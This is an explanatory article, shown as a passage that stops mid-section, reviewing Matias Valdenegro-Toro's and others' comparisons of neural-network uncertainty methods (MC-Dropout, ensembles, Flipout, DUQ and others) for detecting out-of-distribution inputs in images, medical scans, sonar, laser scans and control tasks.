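# Matias Valdenegro-Toro's comparisons of uncertainty methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

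## What do these studies compare, and how do they score it?

Matias Valdenegro-Toro is an assistant professor of machine learning at the University of Groningen whose experiments compare methods for estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. For a doctoral thesis at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, *Deep Neural Networks For Marine Debris Detection In Sonar Images* (2019), Valdenegro-Toro applied neural networks to 2,069 sonar images of debris on the floor of a small water tank. According to Valdenegro-Toro's *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2023), four years at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Bremen followed, and the post at Groningen began in February 2022.

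The experiments start from a known problem, which is that neural network classifiers can be confident about inputs unlike their training data. A classifier returns one probability for each class it was trained on, and these probabilities add up to one. A clothing classifier that receives a handwritten digit will still divide the probability among shirts, sandals and bags, and can give most of it to one of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

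The digit is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input for the clothing classifier because it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A new picture of a shirt from the same collection is an in-distribution (ID) input. Most of the studies train a network on one dataset, run it on new images from that dataset and on images from another, and test whether the network's uncertainty separates the two groups.

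*Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) presents the procedure as a classroom exercise. Students train a network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and then run it on CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They reduce each image's class probabilities to one uncertainty score, plot a histogram of the scores for each dataset, and look for a threshold that separates the two.

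The research version, *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), compares six methods and a plain network. It uses MNIST (handwritten digits) as the OOD set for Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and SVHN as the OOD set for CIFAR10. Every method uses the same modest convolutional network, because the aim was a fair comparison rather than a record score. Besides the usual comparison of ID test images with OOD images, the study compares training images with OOD images and with ID test images. With enough training data, uncertainty should no longer distinguish training images from ID test images, so a good result in that comparison is that it cannot separate them.

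### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data cannot remove it. The standard example, which appears in van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, is a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8, so you can't tell from the image which digit the writer meant.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. A classifier trained on only five pictures of sandals has little information for recognizing a sixth with an unusual shape. Training it on five thousand would probably solve the problem. The digit among the clothes is the extreme case, because the training data contain nothing like it.

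The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the definitions suggest. In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) lists visual similarity between classes as epistemic, which would seem to include the ambiguous 3. Presumably the uncertainty is epistemic if a better-trained model could tell the classes apart from the same image. Valdenegro-Toro also calls OOD detection the final goal of estimating epistemic uncertainty, which is why these studies rely on it so heavily as a test.

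### The Bayesian formulation

Ordinary training finds one setting of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps them all in play, with a probability for each. Its prediction is the average of the predictions from every possible setting, each counted in proportion to how probable that setting is given the training data D:

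p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the input, y the class and w the weights. The term p(w | D) is the posterior, and the whole expression is the posterior predictive distribution. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. The practical substitute is to draw T settings of the weights from some approximation to the posterior and average their predictions:

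p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

Much of the difference between the methods lies in where the T settings come from. Two of the six methods do without them.

### How each method produces a score

MC-Dropout gets its samples from dropout, a training technique that sets random activations (the intermediate numbers a layer passes on) to zero. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but MC-Dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes of the same image give different probabilities. Valdenegro-Toro sets each activation before the last layer to zero with probability 0.25, makes 50 passes and averages the probabilities.

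The case for treating dropout as Bayesian comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), who proved in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that dropout training amounts to approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) question this interpretation in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, so dropout with an untuned rate looks more like an average over many related networks. The objection applies to the low-shot study, which gives a single drop rate for all its training sets.

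Mobiny, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) introduced MC-DropConnect in *DropConnect Is Effective in Modeling Uncertainty of Bayesian Deep Networks*. It sets random weights to zero instead of activations. In a ten-class network, dropping one activation before the output removes the effect of all ten of its weights, whereas DropConnect drops each weight independently. The rest of the procedure is the same, including the 50 passes and the 0.25.

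A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, usually five, each trained on the same data in a different order and from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. Training leads the copies to agree on familiar images, and the hope is that they will disagree on unfamiliar ones. But on a two-dimensional toy problem, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the copies were too alike, and the ensemble remained certain far from the training data.

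Flipout belongs to a family of methods that replace each weight with a Gaussian distribution and learn its mean and spread. Training requires drawing weights at random. Sharing one draw across a batch of images makes the learning signal noisy, but a separate draw for every image takes too much computation. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) makes one draw of the noise and flips its signs at random for each image. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, a flipped draw has the same distribution as a new one. This helps with training, while at prediction time the uncertainty again comes from 50 passes with freshly drawn weights.

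The method's standard training objective rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from a prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before any data arrive. In the low-shot study, Valdenegro-Toro removed the prior so that the method would learn across all training set sizes. Without that penalty, the objective favours ever narrower Gaussians around the single best-fitting setting of the weights, so the result is at best loosely related to a Bayesian posterior.

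Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) needs only one pass. The network maps an image to a point in a feature space, and each class c has a centre e_c there. The score for a class is

K_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

where d_c is the distance from the image's point to the centre (after a class-specific linear map) and σ is a fixed length scale. At a distance of one σ the score is 0.61, and at three σ it is 0.01. The class with the nearest centre is the prediction, and the distance to that centre is the uncertainty. These scores need not add up to one, so an image can be far from everything. Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that the distance reflects both kinds of uncertainty but that they have no formal way to separate them.

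DUQ is also hard to train. Its inventors update the centres with a running average, but this did not converge on small training sets, so Valdenegro-Toro learned the centres by gradient descent. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), DUQ failed to reach reasonable quality on two larger image datasets until the experimenters replaced part of its training procedure. Results for "DUQ" in different papers may therefore come from rather different models.

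Gradient uncertainty starts from an ordinary trained network. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, treat the predicted class ŷ as the true label and compute the gradient of the training loss, −log p(ŷ), with respect to each weight. A large overall gradient means that the network would need major changes to accommodate its own answer, which they call "re-learning stress". The method's weakness is that when the network gives ŷ a probability near one, the loss and its gradient are both near zero, even if the answer is absurd.

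The costs differ a good deal. The table compares each method, with the settings of the low-shot study, to one plain network.

| Method | Training | One prediction | Approximates a Bayesian posterior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | Same as ordinary dropout | 50 passes | Yes, though the reading is disputed |
| MC-DropConnect | Same as ordinary DropConnect | 50 passes | Yes, by a similar argument |
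| Deep ensemble | 5 networks | 5 passes, 5 times the memory | Not by design |
| Flipout | 2 numbers per random weight, about twice the computation of shared noise | 50 passes | Yes with a prior, doubtful without |
| DUQ | 1 network, plus a gradient penalty in the original recipe | 1 pass | No |
| Gradient uncertainty | No change | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | No |

DUQ trains a single network, but van Amersfoort and colleagues penalize the gradient of its scores with respect to the input. Training must then differentiate that gradient, which adds computation at every step. At prediction, DUQ needs one pass, compared with five for the ensemble. In the low-shot study, all the randomness is at the last layer, so a careful implementation of the 50 passes could run the rest of the network only once.

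Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe their ensemble method as non-Bayesian, but Valdenegro-Toro counts ensembling among the approximations to a full Bayesian network. The label makes little difference here, since the average over five networks has the same form as the sampled integral.

### Entropy and disagreement

Predictive entropy turns a set of class probabilities into one number:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

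Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

Suppose two ensemble members classify the same image into one of two classes. One predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325 nats. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. The difference between the two entropies, 0.368 nats, measures how much the members disagree. Mobiny and colleagues use this difference, the mutual information between the label and the weights, to measure epistemic uncertainty.

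Suppose instead that both members predict (0.5, 0.5). The average again has an entropy of 0.693, but the disagreement is zero. Predictive entropy therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between confident members from uncertainty that both members share. The low-shot study nonetheless uses predictive entropy and maximum probability (the probability of the top class) to detect OOD inputs, so its rankings concern total uncertainty, even though its title refers to epistemic uncertainty. The choice of measure may matter. In tests with CIFAR10 as the ID data, *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information separated ID from OOD images most reliably among the three epistemic measures it compared.

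### AUC

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input. For example, if three ID images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD images have 0.5 and 0.7, there are six pairs to compare. The OOD image at 0.7 has a higher uncertainty than all three ID images, and the one at 0.5 has a higher uncertainty than two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the network is typically more certain about OOD images than about ID images.

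When Oberdiek and colleagues separated correctly classified digits from letters, the size of the gradient gave an AUC of about 0.87 and entropy gave 0.88, so the backward pass needed to compute the gradient did not improve detection in that test.

AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a deployed system still needs one, and the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs usually overlap. Valdenegro Toro (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Computer Vision and Robotics*, shows the highest and lowest entropies for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The highest differ visibly, at 1.58 and 2.15, but the lowest are practically zero in both. An AUC also applies only to the pair of datasets it was measured on. Inputs can fall outside the training distribution in unlimited ways, and a method that distinguishes digits from clothes may miss an unfamiliar kind of shoe.

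### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure the shortfall, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

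Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is their accuracy and conf is their average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.9 and 48 of these are right. Their accuracy is 0.8, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.1. The other 40 have confidence 0.4 and 18 are right, so their accuracy is 0.45 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The formula takes absolute values, so overconfidence in the first bin and underconfidence in the second do not cancel.

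Gradient uncertainty doesn't yield a probability, so Valdenegro-Toro rescales the gradient score g to run from 0 to 1 and treats 1 − g as the confidence. This rescaling doesn't ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, so a poor ECE is unsurprising.

Good calibration on ID data does not imply good OOD detection. A clothing classifier that gives every garment a confidence of 0.9 and is right nine times in ten has an ECE of zero. If it also gives every digit a confidence of 0.9, it can't distinguish digits from garments, and its AUC is 0.5 (counting ties as half). The ECE doesn't reflect this failure because it is computed only on garments. Calibration can also worsen without affecting detection. Halving every confidence, for garments and digits alike, would raise the ECE to 0.45 and leave the AUC unchanged.

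Training for accuracy can discard information that detection needs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues, who developed DUQ, imagine data with two features, both usually near zero, where only the sign of the first determines the class. An input of (1, 1000) is far from normal, yet the best possible classifier ignores the second feature and answers with its usual confidence. The early layers of a deep network can lose information in the same way, and may map an OOD image to the features of an ordinary one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse. DUQ's gradient penalty is meant to discourage it, though they admit that their explanation of why the penalty works is speculative.

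In the low-shot study, MC-Dropout, MC-DropConnect and Flipout randomize only the last layer, so they can't correct for feature collapse in earlier layers. If a digit and a shirt reach the last layer as the same 256 numbers, all 50 random versions of that layer will treat them identically. An ensemble has five separately trained sets of early layers, and some of them may keep the two apart. Even so, Valdenegro-Toro found that other methods did better than ensembles in some tests of ID against OOD images, although ensembles were among the best-calibrated methods.

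## Which methods work best on images, and how much training data do they need?

In the low-shot study, Valdenegro-Toro trained the six methods and a plain network on training sets of nine sizes, from 1 to 5,000 images per class ("low-shot" refers to the small ones). Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10 both have ten classes, so the sets ranged from 10 to 50,000 images. Valdenegro-Toro ran five trials at each size, each with a new random draw of images, to get a mean and a standard deviation. CIFAR10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so its five trials at the largest size used the same images and differed only through the randomness of training.

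Valdenegro-Toro then computed an AUC for each of the study's three comparisons. The AUCs for Test/OOD (new garments against digits) and Train/OOD (training garments against digits) should be close to 1. The AUC for Train/Test (training garments against new ones) should fall to about 0.5 as the training set grows.

With one training image per class, a network can memorize its ten garments and give high uncertainty for every other image. Train/OOD will then be close to 1, but Test/OOD may be near 0.5 because the network can be as uncertain about a new shirt as about a digit. Once training and test images have the same distribution of uncertainty, Train/OOD and Test/OOD must be equal. Test/OOD is the result that matters in practice, since a deployed classifier mostly receives images of new garments.

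### Results as the training sets grew

Most of the results appear as plots, so the findings are mainly trends. Test/OOD detection improved with more data for every method, more visibly with entropy than with maximum probability. Train/Test detection started high and fell steadily, as expected. Train/OOD detection started high and fell for most methods, but stayed almost constant for ensembles and rose for DUQ and gradient uncertainty. Train/OOD detection probably fell because a large training set contains garments that the network can't fit with full confidence, and because all methods became more confident as the data increased, perhaps about digits too.

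On training images, every method except gradient uncertainty was well calibrated at all training set sizes. This is easy to achieve, since a network that has memorized its training images is both confident and correct on them. On test images, most methods were poorly calibrated with small training sets and improved with larger ones. Deep ensembles and Flipout did best.

DUQ was the least confident method, with entropy peaking at around 50 images per class. Valdenegro-Toro interprets its low confidence on small training sets as correctly reflecting the model's lack of knowledge, and concludes that DUQ estimates epistemic uncertainty excellently. Its calibration results were weaker, with ECE unstable at some training set sizes and mixed below 50 images per class. A method with low confidence can still be miscalibrated if its accuracy is higher than its confidence.

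Gradient uncertainty did worst, with poor Test/OOD detection and the highest calibration error on both training and test images. With fewer than 250 training images per class, it was poorly calibrated even on those images. Valdenegro-Toro tried several ways to reduce the gradient to one number and kept the one that did best on most metrics (the sum of absolute values), so a poor choice of reduction doesn't explain the result.

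Ensembles were slightly more accurate than the other methods in most settings, although MC-Dropout and MC-DropConnect were about as accurate below 10 images per class. In some Test/OOD settings, other methods detected unfamiliar images better than ensembles did. No method was best throughout, and neither entropy nor maximum probability was always the better score. Detection and test calibration improved gradually with more training images, with no obvious minimum, so how many are enough depends on the application.

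### How the design affects the ranking

The study compares particular versions of these methods. Its network has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The dropout version applies dropout only before the last layer, and might rank differently if it applied dropout throughout.

Flipout's lack of a prior is a bigger problem in this study than it would be elsewhere, because a prior has the most influence when data are scarce, and that is also when a Bayesian method should help most. Flipout's good calibration therefore isn't evidence for or against a Bayesian network with a prior. Likewise, the DUQ results apply only to the modified version.

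Models given more images also trained for longer. Each model made 100 passes over its data in batches of 64, which means 100 weight updates with 10 images and about 78,000 with 50,000 images. Valdenegro-Toro reports that all models converged, but a network's confidence can keep rising after its accuracy has levelled off, so some of the growth in confidence may come from longer training rather than from more data.

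### A Bayesian network that keeps its prior

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested small training sets with the prior included. Their network gives each weight a Gaussian distribution, as Flipout does, and is trained with a prior that they tuned. They compared it with a plain network of the same architecture on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits. The OOD images were clothing, Japanese characters, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and letters in various fonts. The table shows the average AUC over these four sets, with entropy as the score.

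| Digits per class | Plain network, accuracy | Plain network, AUC | Bayesian network, accuracy | Bayesian network, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84.2% | 0.47 | 92.6% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 88.3% | 0.73 | 95.2% | 0.92 |
| 500 | 97.0% | 0.79 | 97.9% | 0.96 |

The Bayesian network detected OOD images better when trained on 50 digits per class than the plain network did when trained on 500. It also classified digits more accurately, which could account for part of its lead with the smaller training sets. But at 500 digits per class, the two were almost equally accurate, and the Bayesian network's AUC for OOD detection was still 0.16 higher.

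Pretraining removed most of this advantage. For CIFAR10, Raina and Schmah started both networks from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used 500 CIFAR10 images per class. The average AUCs were 0.905 for the plain network and 0.912 for the Bayesian one. So the amount of data a method needs depends heavily on what the network has already learned. The low-shot study could not measure this effect because it trained its networks from scratch.

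The choice of score mattered too. With 100 digits per class, Raina and Schmah also tried the maximum logit, which is the highest class score before conversion to probabilities. Using it lowered the plain network's AUC from 0.73 to 0.50 and raised the Bayesian network's from 0.92 to 0.94. On CIFAR10, mutual information reached an AUC of only 0.69, which they suspect is due to the form of the prior. Their comparison includes neither ensembles nor MC-Dropout, so it supports ranking Bayesian networks with priors above plain networks but doesn't rank the other methods.

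### Sub-ensembles

Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, proposed an approximation to a deep ensemble that needs less computation. The method trains one complete network and freezes its early layers. It then trains further copies of the last layers on top of the frozen part, starting from new random weights and using the full training set. At prediction, the early layers run once, each copy of the last layers produces class probabilities, and the ensemble averages them. Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, adds the rationale that convolutional networks learn a hierarchy of features, which the ensemble members should be able to share.

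If a fraction s of one network's computation is in the shared layers, an ensemble of N members speeds up by

speedup = N / (s + N(1 − s))

With five members and 80% of the computation shared, the speedup is 5 / (0.8 + 1.0), or about 2.8. It can never exceed the number of members, N, however much computation they share.

Valdenegro-Toro reports speedups of 1.5 to 2.5 times on CIFAR10 and 5 to 15 times on SVHN, based on counts of arithmetic operations rather than measured running times. The largest ensemble had 15 members, so a speedup of 15 means that they shared nearly all their computation. That version copied only the final classification layers, and extra members hardly improved its negative log-likelihood (a measure of how much probability the model gives to the right answers). Copying more of the network brought this measure close to that of a full ensemble, with a speedup of 2 to 5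 times.

Sub-ensembles also made more classification errors than full ensembles. On CIFAR10 the error was around 2% higher, and on SVHN it rose further as the copies included fewer layers. Across ten runs, the sub-ensemble's error correlated strongly with that of the first network it was built on.

Valdenegro-Toro tested OOD detection with SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR10 as the OOD data. Using entropy, a sub-ensemble of five members had an AUC of 0.957, against 0.986 for a full ensemble of five. With 15 members, the figures were 0.973 and 0.996. These are good results, but the one-member results show how much a single training run can matter. With one member, a sub-ensemble and a deep ensemble are both ordinary networks, yet their AUCs were 0.655 and 0.787, a gap more than four times as large as the one at five members. Averaging should reduce such variation, though less in a sub-ensemble,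 because all its members depend on the same early layers.

Sub-ensembles did much worse in an independent test. For *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) built sub-ensembles of ten members on CIFAR10 and got AUCs of about 0.50, which is no better than chance. They copied only the last linear layer. With the usual loss, training a linear layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so different starting weights all lead towards the same solution, and the ten copies probably ended up nearly identical. The benchmark also scores OOD images by disagreement between members, which is zero when the members are identical. Valdenegro-Toro used total entropy, which still reflects a single network's uncertainty when all copies agree, and on SVHN even his smallest copies had two layers. The two results are compatible, but the performance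 of sub-ensembles evidently depends on how much of the network is copied.

### Larger networks and full training sets

The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues covers 23 methods, including most of those in the low-shot study. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR10, fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on ImageNet, and ran each method three times. "Near" OOD images resemble the training data, and "far" ones, such as textures, do not. The table gives the mean AUCs.

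| Method | CIFAR10, near | CIFAR10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.765 | 0.773 |
| Bayesian network with Gaussian weights | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not reported | not reported |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
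| Sub-ensemble | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.681 | 0.733 |

Ensembles led this group on both datasets, whereas in the low-shot study they were weaker in some Test/OOD settings. On CIFAR10, every other method in the table did worse than the plain network. That includes MC-Dropout, which had randomness throughout the network, so its restriction to the last layer in the low-shot study can't be its only weakness. But much else differed between the two studies. Hofman and colleagues used ten ensemble members instead of five, a drop rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25, and disagreement instead of total entropy.

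Changing only the uncertainty score can change how the methods rank. On CIFAR10 against SVHN, the pairing used in the low-shot study, the deep ensemble reached an AUC of 0.948 with mutual information and MC-Dropout reached 0.898. When Hofman and colleagues instead measured how often the ensemble's members disagreed on the top class, its AUC fell to 0.877, because members usually agree on the top class even for OOD images. A different score can also improve an ensemble's results. The credal wrapper takes the same ten trained networks and records the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class. Its uncertainty score, based on that range, raised the CIFAR10 results from 0.901 to 0.918 and from 0.928 to 0.952 without further training.

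MC-Dropout ranks higher in a second benchmark from 2026, *VOLTA*. Ray and Srivastava (2026) trained on CIFAR10 and used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, as the OOD set. MC-Dropout had an AUC of 0.842, against 0.777 for a plain network with temperature scaling, a method that recalibrates confidence after training. On the same datasets, Hofman and colleagues reported 0.838 for MC-Dropout and 0.874 for temperature scaling. MC-Dropout scored almost the same in both benchmarks, but it looks more useful in *VOLTA* because the plain network was much weaker there. Hofman and colleagues trained their plain network for 200 passes over the data, compared with at most 80 for Ray and Srivastava.

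Ray and Srivastava also found, as the low-shot study did, that the best-calibrated method isn't always the best detector. Their own method, VOLTA, had the lowest ECE, 0.010, and an AUC of 0.802. A hyperbolic classifier, which represents images in a curved space, had the highest AUC, 0.861, and an ECE of 0.092. They argue that strong detection generally comes at the expense of calibration, but MC-Dropout is a counterexample in their own results, with better detection than VOLTA and the second-lowest ECE, 0.0185. Their table doesn't include deep ensembles, so it can't show how ensembles compare.

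Hofman and colleagues recommend deep ensembles to anyone who needs one method for several tasks. Training one on CIFAR10 takes about five hours, compared with half an hour for a single network. When that takes too long, they suggest deep deterministic uncertainty, which trains one network and measures how improbable an image's features are under Gaussians fitted to the classes. It nearly matched the ensemble on near OOD images for CIFAR10 (0.899) and beat it on far ones (0.935). On near OOD images for ImageNet it scored 0.681, well below the plain network, so the advice doesn't hold for every dataset.

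### Generating medical images

The ranking of methods changes again when the network produces an image instead of a class. In *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) trained a CycleGAN to convert T1-weighted brain MRI scans into T2-weighted ones. A CycleGAN doesn't need matched pairs of scans because it learns to translate in both directions and is trained to recover the original image after translating it there and back.

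Their version predicts a mean and a variance for every pixel. Repeated passes or ensemble members give several such predictions. The average of the variances is the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the epistemic uncertainty. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro gave the network brain CT scans and photographs of faces as OOD inputs, and computed an AUC for each kind of uncertainty.

| Method | CT, epistemic | CT, aleatoric | Faces, epistemic | Faces, aleatoric |
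|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Flipout | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that epistemic uncertainty can detect OOD inputs and that aleatoric uncertainty fails for every method except Flipout. Their results only partly support this. MC-Dropout's aleatoric uncertainty did as well as its epistemic uncertainty on CT scans and better on faces. The ensemble detected faces no better than chance, and MC-DropConnect usually assigned lower uncertainty to a face than to an MRI scan. With epistemic uncertainty, only Flipout detected faces better than CT scans, and only slightly, though one would expect a face to be easier to recognize as foreign than another kind of brain scan.

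MC-Dropout performed best of the four methods here, but it dropped half of the activations in its layers, while MC-DropConnect dropped one weight in twenty. The difference in their results may come more from the drop rates than from the methods.

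## Do the rankings hold for sonar, control tasks and brain signals?

The ranking of the methods changes again with other kinds of data. Ensembles do best on laser scans and blurred game screens, while MC-Dropout does best on brain signals. There is no ranking of OOD detectors for sonar, the subject of Valdenegro-Toro's doctorate, because the sonar experiments measured something else.

### Sonar

Water absorbs and scatters light, so underwater robots often rely on sonar, which builds an image from the echoes of sound pulses. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of noise in sonar images, including the vehicle, other sonars, marine life, and echoes that bounce off the surface or seabed on their way back. The images also contain speckle, a graininess from the imaging process. An object's echo and shadow depend on the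 viewing angle, so the same bottle can look quite different from two sides.

A network trained on one sonar survey may fail on the next. Aubard and colleagues describe a pipeline detector whose average precision was 98% on its training data but 15% on data from another date and altitude. Both datasets showed pipelines, so a distribution shift can harm detection even without a new class of object.

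Labelled sonar images are scarce, partly because military users keep theirs secret and partly because collecting them at sea is slow and expensive. Marine debris is especially hard to image because most of it is centimetres across, and each pixel of a common side-scan sonar covers about 10 cm. Valdenegro-Toro found no public sonar dataset of marine debris for the 2019 thesis, and used a sensor that resolves 2.3 mm per pixel at close range in a tank measuring 3 by 2 by 4 metres. Using a tank meant that every object could be identified, but it limited the positions from which the vehicle could view them.

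The main sonar study with uncertainty estimates is about patch matching, in which a network predicts whether two small sonar images show the same object. A robot can use these matches to track objects or build a map. *Improving Sonar Image Patch Matching via Deep Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2017) reports an AUC of 0.91 for a convolutional network, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for classical methods that match hand-designed features.

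In *Forward-Looking Sonar Patch Matching* (2021), Mallick, Plöger and Valdenegro-Toro tried to improve on this with 39,840 training pairs and 7,440 test pairs, made from 2,627 labelled images of objects in the tank. The objects in the test pairs did not appear in the training pairs, so a network could not succeed by memorizing them. They trained each network ten times. A "two-channel" network receives both images together, while a "siamese" network processes them separately with shared weights and then compares the results.

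| Network | Mean matching AUC | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, two-channel | 0.955 ± 0.009 | 51,000 |
| VGG, siamese | 0.949 ± 0.005 | 3.3 million |
| DenseNet, siamese | 0.921 ± 0.016 | 16.7 million |

Each of these AUCs is the chance that a random matching pair gets a higher matching score than a random non-matching pair. They measure how well the network tells matching pairs from non-matching ones, not how well its uncertainty identifies out-of-distribution inputs, so they aren't comparable with the AUCs for OOD detection.

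Mallick and colleagues averaged the scores of one two-channel DenseNet and one siamese DenseNet, and the best pair reached 0.978. Across five pairs, averaging beat the better network in each pair by 0.005 to 0.011. This is a useful gain in accuracy, but Mallick and colleagues didn't use the disagreement between the two networks as a measure of uncertainty. The pairs also differ from the deep ensembles in the image studies because each combines two different architectures.

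Mallick and colleagues measured uncertainty with MC-Dropout on the two-channel network. They made 20 passes for each test pair, took the standard deviation of the matching score, and looked at the pairs with the highest and lowest values. The least certain pairs often included patches from the edge of the sonar's field of view, and the team describes them as close to out of distribution. That is plausible, but such patches are also partly cut off and noisy, which would make them hard to match however much training data the network had. The standard deviation also depends on the score itself. The network's last step squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1, so the same random disturbance moves a score of 0.5 much further than a score of 0.99. A pair can therefore rank as uncertain simply because its score is near the middle.

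Mallick and colleagues had no separate set of OOD inputs, and computed neither an AUC for the uncertainty nor a calibration error. Their study shows that MC-Dropout gives believable results on a selection of sonar pairs, but not whether it would detect an unfamiliar object or whether another method would do so better.

The data for a proper test now exist. *The Marine Debris Forward-Looking Sonar Datasets* (Valdenegro-Toro, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) released the tank images together with 2,150 images of objects on an underwater turntable and about 7,000 unlabelled images from a flooded quarry. It mentions OOD detection as a possible use but reports no uncertainty results. The turntable set includes a wrench, a pipe and a drink sachet, which are not classes in the tank set, so one could train a model on the tank images and test it on these objects. But the turntable images also differ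 in setting and viewing distance, so a fair test would need turntable images of familiar objects, such as cans and tires, to check that the detector was responding to the object and not to the turntable.

Other groups have done little work on this. Aubard and colleagues found in their survey only four papers on OOD detection in sonar and two on uncertainty.

### Laser scans

Robots also use laser scanners to sense their surroundings, and Veeramacheneni and Valdenegro-Toro (2022) compared methods directly on laser scans in *A Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection*. They trained a network to label each point in 3D scans of outdoor scenes, then gave it scans of indoor rooms and, separately, the outdoor scans with the colour removed to imitate a sensor failure. The table gives AUCs for 20 ensemble members or 20 passes, with maximum probability as the score.

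| Method | Indoor rooms | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.893 | 0.770 |
| Flipout | 0.773 | 0.630 |
| MC-Dropout | 0.598 | 0.684 |

Ensembles led on both tests, while Flipout and MC-Dropout swapped ranks between them. Flipout kept its prior in this study, unlike in the low-shot one. The network used Flipout in its last three layers but dropout in only one place. Most of the ensemble's advantage came from the first few members. On indoor rooms, its AUC rose from 0.620 with one member to 0.840 with five, but only to 0.893 with twenty.

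The AUC here measures detection on single points, not whole scans. In one indoor scan, the ensemble flagged most points as unfamiliar but confidently labelled a few wall points as buildings. Those points count as detection failures, even though the label is partly right. A score for the whole scan might have been much better.

### Control tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns a task by trial and error, guided by rewards. For *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained agents on three standard simulated tasks. In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In the pendulum task, it applies a turning force to swing a pendulum up and hold it there. The third task is the video game Pong, which the agent plays from images of the screen.

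They created OOD inputs for the first two tasks by changing the physics. For cartpole, they set gravity, the force of the push, the length of the pole and the masses of the cart and pole to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. For the pendulum, the range was a twentieth to twenty times. For Pong, they added noise, blur or pixelation to the screen. They then tested the uncertainty methods on the altered versions in which the trained agent failed.

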